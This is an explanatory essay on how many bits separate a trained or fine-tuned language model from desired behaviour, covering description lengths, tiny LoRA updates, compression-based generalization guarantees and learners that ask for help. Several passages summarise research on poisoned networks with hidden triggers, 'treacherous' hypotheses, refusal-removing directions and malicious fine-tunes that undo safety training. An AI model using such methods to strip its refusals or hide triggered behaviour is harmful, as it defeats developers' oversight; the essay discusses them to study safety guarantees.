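Developers can reduce the problem by training more on the tasks they care about. If they devote 1 per cent of the training sequences to a family of rare tasks and achieve the same gap of 0.01 bits, Li and Teng's theorem limits the extra squared error on that family, compared with an ideal predictor for it, to about 9. This limit applies to the average over the family, so the model can still make large errors on a task that is rare even within those sequences.

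## How improbable is a trained network under its own starting distribution?

Before training starts, software sets each parameter of a network to a random value, usually drawn from a bell curve. This starting distribution gives every function a natural prior weight, which is the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. Simple functions have surprisingly large weights, so their mistake bounds are low, but a trained language model is far from simple. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) puts the chance of drawing one small model at about one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a bound of 1.2 billion mistakes. That bound is probably too high, but other ways of measuring language models also give bounds far above the number of corrections people can supply.

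### Random networks favour simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes experiments on a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, it would be extremely improbable for even two of those settings to produce the same function.

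Some functions appeared repeatedly. Their frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With 2¹²⁸ functions, the r-th most common has probability about 1/(89r). The table converts these probabilities into mistake bounds.

| Position of the target | Prior weight under Zipf's law | Mistake bound |
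|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 89 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 89,000 | 16 |
| 1 million | 1 in 89 million | 26 |
| Last | 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 134 |

With equal weights, the bound would be 128 for every function. Under Zipf's law, it is smaller for only about 1 per cent of the functions and slightly larger for the rest. The lower rows are also extrapolated, since ten billion samples are too few to estimate probabilities far below one in ten billion.

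The most common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their list of 128 answers. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) suggests an intuitive reason, which is that complex functions typically require the parameters to meet more conditions, and each condition leaves fewer settings that qualify. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved a related result for wide ReLU networks in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. For a 1,000-bit input, changing a random network's answer requires flipping at least about five bits on average, whereas flipping one well-chosen bit is almost always enough for a function chosen at random.

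This weighting could remove the parameter count from the mistake bound. The network in the experiment has about 2,000 parameters, so counting all its possible settings at 16 bits per parameter would give a bound of about 32,000 mistakes, and adding parameters would raise that bound without limit. But Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can compute all the functions, adding parameters barely changes the functions' probabilities.

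Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias explains why networks do well on new inputs. They used a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial parameters are more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the same 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network did well on simple targets, and the weakly biased one did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

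Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, which gives them a mistake bound of about 45 instead of 128. This bias was too weak for good predictions, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and simple functions keep a substantial share of the total weight.

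### Training is not random sampling

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step, rather than drawing them at random until some fit the data, so it could favour functions quite different from those common among random networks.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, stopping each one when it first classified all its training examples correctly. They compared how often training produced each function with an estimate of how often random sampling would produce it, given the same training examples. The two probabilities matched closely for several kinds of network and for tasks that included classifying images and film reviews. Changing the training algorithm or its settings made smaller but measurable differences.

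If the match were exact, a developer could bound the expected number of mistakes by retraining from a new random start after each one, until the network fits all the corrections so far. Each new network would be a random draw from the starting distribution, restricted to networks that fit those corrections. The expected number of mistakes would therefore be at most ln(1/P) for a target with prior weight P, provided that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the current network.

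The evidence for a match comes from small tasks and wide networks, and the estimate of random sampling relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds that the match breaks down when networks learn features, that is, when they build new internal representations of their inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

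The volume hypothesis is the broader idea that, among networks that fit the training data, training tends to find the kinds that take up the most volume in parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version, in which training is equivalent to random sampling, is probably false for real networks. Training settles quickly in directions where the loss changes steeply and slowly in directions where it is nearly flat, so it doesn't spread evenly over a low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given region is roughly proportional to the region's volume.

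### Measuring the volume around a language model

A language model is too complex to turn up in any feasible random sample. Scherlis and Belrose therefore start from a trained network and estimate the probability of drawing nearby parameters that produce almost identical behavior. They call this probability the network's local volume.

Two networks count as behaving "almost identically" if the probabilities they give to each possible next token differ, on average, by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. That is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57 per cent of the time. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the average covers 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in total.

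The basic method has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move away from the trained network in that direction until the difference in behaviour reaches 0.01 nats, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for many directions, and combine the distances into an estimate of the volume, giving each point its probability under the starting distribution.

The third step is difficult because volume in n dimensions grows like rⁿ, where r is the radius. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume, ignoring the effect of the bell curve. Almost all of the volume therefore lies in rare directions in which changing the parameters has little effect, and a random search is very unlikely to find them.

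Importance sampling reduces this problem by picking promising directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Scherlis and Belrose found these directions using Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps records of how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. This raised the estimated volume, and they put the probability of drawing Pythia 31M at about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Each factor of 10 adds about 3.32 bits, so the description length is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter.

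### Why the estimate exceeds the size of the file

Storing Pythia 31M at 16 bits per parameter takes about 496 million bits, and the resulting file specifies the network completely. A description of the network's approximate behaviour shouldn't need to be more than twice as long as that file.

The main reason is that even the improved method tends to underestimate the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a line drawn from the center in a random direction runs partly along the short axes, so it almost always leaves the region at a distance of about 1.4. The basic method would therefore overstate the description length by 2.8 bits per parameter, and by more if the axes were more unequal.

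The chance that the method overestimates the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most one in 10ᵐ, so we can treat 1.2 billion bits as an upper limit on the length for this threshold. The true figure could be much lower. The method also ignores parameter settings elsewhere that produce the same behavior, such as those with reordered hidden units.

Some of the excess may be real. If training moves a parameter far from its usual starting range, the bell curve gives the new value very little weight. At five standard deviations from the centre, for example, the probability density is about 2^18 times lower than at the centre, which adds 18 bits. A file format that uses the same number of bits for every value doesn't add these bits.

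Accepting a looser match would reduce the number of bits only slightly. For Pythia, the estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to the threshold raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 nat would remove about 3 of the 39 bits per parameter.

The estimate also can't be used directly in Bushnaq's mistake bound, because Scherlis and Belrose require a match only on average over ordinary text. The bound requires a match on every possible input, which could take more bits.

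### Does bad behaviour take up less volume?

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one. Both had 3.4 million parameters and learned to classify the same training images, but they also trained the poisoned network to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, even when they measured volume using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

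The poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal network for much of training, probably because the extra goal held back its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images became clearly worse. This fits the idea that bad generalisation requires a longer description. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements could eventually help detect hidden behaviour in AI systems.

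A rare trigger would be much harder to detect than broadly bad performance. Specifying a five-token trigger phrase takes about 86 bits, whereas individual samples of the volume differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a treacherous hypothesis must have a much lower prior weight than a harmless one.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most c, the volume is roughly proportional to c^λ when c is small, so halving c adds about λ bits to the description length.

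Suppose a network has a single parameter w, and its best value is zero. If the loss is w², a tolerance of c allows values between −√c and √c, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the allowed range shrinks only like c^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. For n parameters like the first, λ is n/2, its maximum. Measurements on real networks' training loss give lower values. Pythia's slope of n/2 is an exception, which Scherlis and Belrose attribute to their use of KL divergence or of a bell curve.

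More data makes it worthwhile to specify a network more precisely. In singular learning theory, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N examples, so the main term in the description length is λ × log₂ N. For Qwen2.5-7B and its 150,000 preference pairs, this term alone exceeds 150,000 bits if λ is above about 8,700. For that model, λ can be at most 3.8 billion.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that a code exists whose extra length depends on λ when there is a lot of data. In the Pythia family of language models, estimates of λ also closely tracked how far the models could be compressed, for example by rounding their parameters. But λ gives only the rate at which the length grows, so two networks with the same λ can have very different volumes at a given tolerance.

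### Description lengths from the training curve

Another approach is to describe how to train the network instead of listing its parameters. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the network's current predictions to shorten the message, and both networks then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the text and an exact copy of the trained network.

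We can estimate the network's share of the message by subtracting the bits the text would take with the finished network's predictions from the message's total length. The remainder is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that a simple model in this sense is one that the learner picks up quickly.

This area is large for any language model. An untrained model that guesses among a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has a loss of about 17 bits per token. If the trained model has a loss of 2 bits, the gap starts at 15 bits, and the area reaches 150,000 bits after 10,000 tokens at that gap. For the area to stay smaller than that, the model would have to learn almost everything it will ever know from about 15 pages of text.

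Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, derive a formula for training curves that follow a power law. For language, with an exponent β of about 0.28, it becomes

length ≈ β/(1 − β) × D × g ≈ 0.39 × D × g,

where D is the number of training tokens and g is the loss per token that unlimited further data would remove. If g were 0.01 bits for Qwen2.5-7B after 18 trillion tokens, the length would be about 70 billion bits. Under the same power law, ten times as much text gives a model that is about five times as long to describe.

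The area is only a rough guide. If g were 0.02 bits, the formula would give 140 billion bits, more than the 122 billion in the model's file. Finzi and colleagues point out that the method subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result may not be an upper limit on the true length.

For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the area's expected value is an upper limit on a form of description length. In their tests on image classifiers, the area closely tracked the error on new images, with correlations above 0.9. But language models never fit their training text that closely. The proof also weights each network by how often training would produce it if the labels came from their true distribution, and a learner that doesn't yet know the right answers can't use those weights for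 its vote.

Requential coding, which Finzi and colleagues also use, avoids these problems by giving an explicit code for the network. A stronger teacher model generates the training text for a student model, and the code specifies only how the teacher's choices differ from what the student would have predicted. Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between the two models to the code's length. The total length is therefore a valid mistake bound for a learner that weights networks by the length of this code.

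The lengths from this code are typically several times shorter than the area estimates. *Requential Coding* (2026) also reports better guarantees for language models than researchers could get by assuming that storing each parameter in 4 bits loses no accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits per parameter would be 30 billion bits. Even a code ten times shorter would give a mistake bound 20,000 times the number of preference pairs. So the weighted bound is still vacuous for human corrections when the network starts from random weights.

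### Knowledge or behaviour?

These lengths cover everything a model has learned, including spelling, programming languages and politicians' birth dates. Two networks that refuse the same dangerous requests count as different if they disagree about enough facts. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, factual knowledge alone could take 15 billion bits in Qwen2.5-7B. If the behaviour people want took 150,000 bits, it would be about one part in 100,000 of that, and an estimate of the total would not reveal its size.

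We also can't leave the knowledge out, because behaviour depends on it. For example, a model has to know some chemistry to recognise a dangerous request about chemicals. The useful quantity is therefore the number of extra bits the behaviour takes once the learner has the knowledge.

How improbable a trained network is depends heavily on what the learner starts with. Finzi and colleagues note that the parameters of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, hold megabytes of information, although the rules of chess and the training algorithm are simple to describe. Someone with enough computing power could therefore specify the trained program by describing how to produce it. A similar description of a language model would have to include its training text, which for Qwen2.5-7B would take about 36 trillion bits at 2 bits per token. But if the learner already has the text, or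 a model trained on it, the description needs to specify only what changes after pretraining.

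## How many bits separate a pretrained model from the behaviour we want?

A learner that starts from a pretrained model only has to find the change that turns that model into the desired one. If a code describes the change in ℓ bits, the weighted bound allows at most ℓ mistakes, however many bits the pretrained model takes up. Researchers have found changes of only 208 bits that are useful for mathematics, compared with 122 billion bits for all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B. But the changed models are right only on average, whereas the bound requires a model that is right on every input. Changes that teach a model to refuse harmful requests seem to take more bits, and short changes can remove those refusals.

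### Changing a whole network with 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues made the 208-bit change to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, using 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total.

Their method, TinyLoRA, extends an earlier one called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers. The width of these thin matrices is the rank of the update. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million parameters in a model with eight billion.

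TinyLoRA needs far fewer:

1. For each weight matrix, it finds the few input directions that the matrix amplifies most, and the output directions that go with them. Morris and colleagues used two. Anyone with the pretrained model can recompute these directions, so the update doesn't have to include them.
2. It changes only how the matrix connects those inputs to those outputs. With two directions, that takes a 2 × 2 table of numbers, R.
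3. It builds the table as R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ. The P's are random tables that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the v's. Many matrices can share the same v's, so the whole network can have 13 adjustable numbers, or even just one.

Training is then like turning 13 dials, each of which alters many matrices at once in a direction fixed in advance.

The paper gives two baselines for the same model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The rise from 76 to 91 per cent, a gain of 15 points, comes from runs that trained on GSM8K alone. In another set of runs, which trained on harder problems and took their settings and baseline from a project called SimpleRL-Zoo, 13 parameters raised the score from 88.2 to 91.8 per cent, a gain of 3.6 points. Since the model scores 12 points higher in the second set-up before this training, much of the larger gain may come from learning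 the form of answer that the first requires.

The update did help on harder tests. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

The score also depended on the type of feedback. The 91 per cent comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a grade for each. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in the feedback. A right-or-wrong grade contains at most one bit, which is about correctness. A written solution contains many more, most of them about wording that doesn't affect the score, and supervised training pushes the model to store them all. *Low-Rank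 Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar argument that reinforcement learning needs little capacity.

### The starting model does most of the work

Thirteen numbers are too few to hold the rules of arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) propose much the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained with LoRA. They think the update teaches the model the format of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves most of its knowledge unchanged.

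If this is right, the number of bits should depend heavily on the starting model, and it does. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With reinforcement learning and up to four parameters, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 percentage points. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on one mathematics test with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an 81-million-parameter LoRA. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the change still needed unusually small.

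The 208 bits also leave out the training that produced the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. To measure the distance from the pretrained model, we have to count the bits from that stage too.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide a way to count these bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few training examples. The dispute was hard to settle because the hypothesis lacked a precise definition of "knowledge".

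Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the word with a number of bits. A task consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model θ, is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ}.

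No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, so each measurement is an upper limit that a cleverer program might beat. The researchers tried three kinds of program:

- **Prompts.** The program stores compressed instructions or worked examples and places them before each question.
- **Training data.** The program stores compressed examples, trains the model on them and then answers the questions.
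- **Adapters.** The program stores the parameters of a LoRA update.

Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. The length includes the Python script but not the model or general software libraries.

Without an added program, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 30 per cent on GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits, Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.2 per cent. At least 2,832 of those bits are the script, which leaves at most about 1,500 for instructions or examples. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised the score to 78.4 per cent, and even the longest programs did not improve on that substantially.

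Smaller pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 needed 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "use only lowercase". SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion bits on GSM8K, about the size of a complete new set of parameters at 16 bits each.

The results were very different after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3. Post-training had put the information into the parameters, so the program no longer had to supply it, but the behaviour had not necessarily become simpler. Vergara-Browne and colleagues add that both models' post-training data included material for these two tests, which could explain part of the difference.

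Storing training data also gives a poor mistake bound. The researchers' training set for GSM8K has 395,000 examples and compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example, so a program that stores them all gives a bound 76 times the number of examples. The bound can be lower than the number of corrections only if the corrections have enough in common for a much shorter program to produce the same behaviour.

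### A guarantee for short updates

A short update also limits how much better a model can do on its training questions than on new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this limit to guarantee the accuracy of updates to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters.

The core of the proof has three steps:

1. Consider one update that somebody picked before seeing the training questions. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on m random questions exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²).
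2. Training searches through many updates, and one of them might do well by luck. To allow for this, choose a total risk δ that the guarantee fails, and give an update of ℓ bits a share δ × 2^(−ℓ) of it. These shares add up to at most δ.
3. Set e^(−2mt²) equal to the update's share of the risk and solve for t:

t = √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every update's true accuracy is at least its accuracy on the training questions minus that update's t. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever update the developers end up with, however they found it.

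In the mathematics experiment, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training questions. For a 5 per cent risk, the formula gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues add terms for the randomness in the model's answers and for estimating its training accuracy from a sample, which bring the margin to about 11 points. If the update took 122 billion bits, the formula would give a vacuous margin of about 30,000 points.

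To get such short updates, the researchers first trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a TinyLoRA "student" to imitate it, with 16 parameters at each of 249 places in the network, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. Only the length of the student's update enters the formula, so the teacher could be any size. The students' updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy.

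The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In each, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Lotfi and colleagues had published bounds of this kind for the pretraining of language models in 2023.

A developer who only wants to know a model's average accuracy can do better with a fresh test. If nobody used the test questions to choose the update, ℓ drops out of the formula, and 4,096 questions give a margin of about 2 points. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why training also improves answers to new questions. An update of a few thousand bits is too small to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of training questions, so most of the improvement on those questions has to come from something they share with new questions.

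The table sets these updates beside the full parameter count, and divides each by the 150,000 preference pairs that the Qwen team used.

| Change | Source | Bits | Bits per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to 91% on GSM8K | Morris and colleagues | 208 | 0.001 |
| Pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K | Vergara-Browne and colleagues | 4,358 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Zhu and colleagues | 7,726 | 0.05 |
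| Pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K | Vergara-Browne and colleagues | 1.2 million | 8 |
| Pretrained Olmo 3 7B to its best score on GSM8K | Vergara-Browne and colleagues | 5 million | 33 |
| Pretrained Olmo 3 7B to its best score on IFEval | Vergara-Browne and colleagues | 25 million | 167 |
| All parameters of Qwen2.5-7B | – | 122 billion | 812,000 |

If these lengths were mistake bounds, the first three would be excellent. A learner with a bound of 208 would get at most 0.14 per cent of the 150,000 pairs wrong.

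### Right on average, not on every input

The lengths are not mistake bounds, because the halving algorithm needs a target that is never wrong. The 13-parameter update gets 9 per cent of the test problems wrong, and nobody has shown that any other 208-bit update is perfect.

The weighted vote, which halves a hypothesis's weight after each error, still gives a bound of 2.41 × (208 + m) mistakes, where m is the number of errors the good update itself makes. Over a million problems like those in the test, m would be about 90,000 and the bound about 217,000. The description length contributes only about 500 of those mistakes, so finding an even shorter update would barely lower the bound.

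If an opponent asks only questions that the update gets wrong, m rises in every round and the bound is vacuous. The compression bound doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that future questions are random draws from the same source as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues state this limit and illustrate it with a student trained on database queries, whose guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's.

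The number of bits needed to correct the leftover errors depends on whether they share a pattern. If they follow a simple one, a slightly longer update might fix them all, but unrelated exceptions each need their own correction, as with a model that has many separate triggers. The plateau for Olmo 3 32B is weak evidence that the errors are unrelated, since programs much longer than 1.2 million bits still left about a fifth of the problems unsolved. But the training methods or a lack of ability in the model might also explain the plateau.

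### Too many updates for a vote

Even if one of the 208-bit updates were perfect, no computer could run the vote that the bound requires. There are 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible updates, and each gives a different version of a model with 7.6 billion parameters. If the updates changed only one 16-bit parameter, a vote would be possible, though it would take 65,536 times as much computation as running one model, and changing four parameters would give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ versions.

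With so few parameters, developers can at least search more systematically. Kulkarni and colleagues tested one setting of the parameters at a time on a batch of problems, choosing each new setting with a statistical model fitted to all the scores so far. With up to four parameters, this matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30 per cent of the computation. The advantage faded at eight parameters, and with 64 or 256 the method did worse.

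This search ends with one good update, as ordinary training does. Running 208-bit updates one at a time, without a vote, raises the worst case from 208 mistakes to 2²⁰⁸ − 1. The compression bound avoids this problem because it applies to the one network that the developer runs, but it gives no protection against inputs that an opponent selects.

### Updates for refusing harmful requests

All the tasks so far have answers that a program can check. They don't show how many bits it takes to make a model honest when a lie would earn a better grade, or to keep it from misusing access it has been given. The closest measurements concern refusals.

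Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 updates made the models about as safe as training all the parameters did, and harmed their reasoning less. In a 14-billion-parameter model, updating one type of weight matrix in 16 of the 48 layers was enough. Each of these matrices turns 5,120 numbers into 13,824, so a rank-1 update to it has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 parameters. The 16 updates have 303,104 parameters in total, or about 4.8 million bits at 16 bits per parameter.

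That is 0.002 per cent of the model, but still 32 times the number of Qwen's preference pairs. The true minimum could be far lower, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman were not looking for the shortest description and did not try rounding the parameters or sharing them between layers.

Their main safety test had 310 harmful requests. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would show only that the model fails on fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests. They also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so the result is another average over requests that nobody had adapted to the model. On a small chat model, the method no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness.

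Other studies point to similarly small changes:

- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA improved safety with little loss of general performance. The models it analyses include the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B.
- *One Anchor for All* (2026) describes safety training that changed only 0.03 per cent of the parameters of models that handle images as well as text. On a Gemma model, about 5 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 7 to 8 per cent after training all the parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, 0.03 per cent of the parameters would take up about 37 million bits, plus the bits needed to say which parameters they are.
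- *SafeEvo* (2026) describes a method that restricts safety training to parts of the network that already take part in refusals before that training begins. If the pretrained model already contains most of the machinery for refusing, the update may only have to make the model use it more reliably.

Short descriptions exist for bad behaviour too. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's internal signals largely controls whether it refuses. Removing the direction suppresses refusals, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction is a list of 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits. Specifying whether to add or remove it takes only a few more bits.

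*CSULoRA* (2026) likewise warns that small low-rank updates can weaken refusals. It cites an experiment in which a few malicious examples undid a model's safety training but left the model generally helpful. Narrow training on bad examples can even cause bad behaviour in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that task complexity could measure how much a model's release eases access to unsafe capabilities.

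A learner that weights updates by their length may therefore give a harmful update as much weight as a safe one. Corrections can distinguish the two only on inputs where the updates lead to different answers.

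## What if a single mistake is too many?

If a single mistake could be a disaster, the learner has to ask for the right answer whenever it is unsure, and the logarithmic bound no longer applies. A learner choosing among a million hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes when mistakes are allowed, but may need to ask 999,999 questions when none are. Allowing one mistake removes most of those questions. For an AI system that imitates a person, the number of questions depends mainly on how much prior weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the true one, and nobody knows how to calculate that ratio.

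Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the learner can't tell in advance which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may never be able to go back. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that learners can recover from any error. Without that assumption, the learner needs help from someone who already knows which action is right.

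### Asking instead of guessing

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may ask for help but must never be wrong. In each round of its model, KWIK, the learner either predicts or answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" counts as one query, and the learner then sees the right answer. The goal is to limit the number of queries.

For a finite class H, a learner can avoid every mistake by asking for the correct answer whenever the hypotheses not yet refuted disagree. When they all agree, the learner gives their answer, which must be right because the target is among them. Each query refutes at least one hypothesis and never the target, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 times.

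Li and colleagues describe a bar where one of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who the two people are. The owner therefore needs at most 89 queries, while the halving algorithm would make at most six mistakes.

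Some classes really do require |H| − 1 queries. Suppose a control panel has 50 switches, exactly one of which causes a disaster. Hypothesis 1 is that switch 1 is the dangerous one, hypothesis 2 that switch 2 is, and so on. The learner has to judge each switch in turn:

- For switch 1, one hypothesis gives "dangerous" and the other 49 give "safe". Either answer could be wrong, so the learner asks.
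- If the switch turns out to be safe, this refutes only hypothesis 1.
- The same thing happens with switch 2, and so on. The learner knows which switch is dangerous only after 49 queries.

If each of N hypotheses disagrees with the others on one input, the same argument gives N − 1 queries. The halving algorithm would answer "safe" every time and make at most one mistake, but that mistake would be the disaster.

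The bound is linear instead of logarithmic because a query may rule out only one hypothesis, whereas each mistake by the halving algorithm rules out at least half of the remaining ones.

Any KWIK learner can become an ordinary learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have asked for the answer. Converting in the other direction can make the bound far larger. Li and colleagues consider rules that output "yes" only if every condition on an unknown list holds, where the list is drawn from n possible conditions. An ordinary learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million queries.

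A few infinite classes need very few queries. For example, a learner can find a hidden point on a map by asking for its distance from three places that don't lie on one line. The first answer puts the point on a circle, the second leaves at most two possible positions, and the third identifies the correct one. If the answer is a weighted sum of d known quantities, d queries are enough, but only when the answers are exact. With random errors, the known bound rises to about d³/ε⁴ for an accuracy of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten quantities and an accuracy of 0.1, that is about ten million queries instead of ten.

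### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how many queries a learner saves if it may make up to k mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It counts how many of the remaining hypotheses give each answer, and compares the smaller group with √1,000, or about 32:

- If the smaller group has at least 32 hypotheses, the learner asks. Either answer refutes at least 32 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 31 times.
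- If the smaller group has fewer than 32, the learner predicts the majority's answer. If that is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses remain, and the learner needs at most 30 more queries to find the target without another mistake.

The total is at most 61 queries instead of 999. In general, Sayedi and colleagues proved that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) queries.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, improved this bound. They count mistakes and queries together, and show that the total is at most the largest t for which

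1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. No better bound is possible in terms of |H| alone, because threshold rules reach it. The table gives both results for 1,000 hypotheses.

| Mistakes allowed | Queries, Sayedi and colleagues' formula | Mistakes and queries together, Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
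| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

With nine mistakes allowed, the learner needs no queries at all, because the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes on 1,000 hypotheses.

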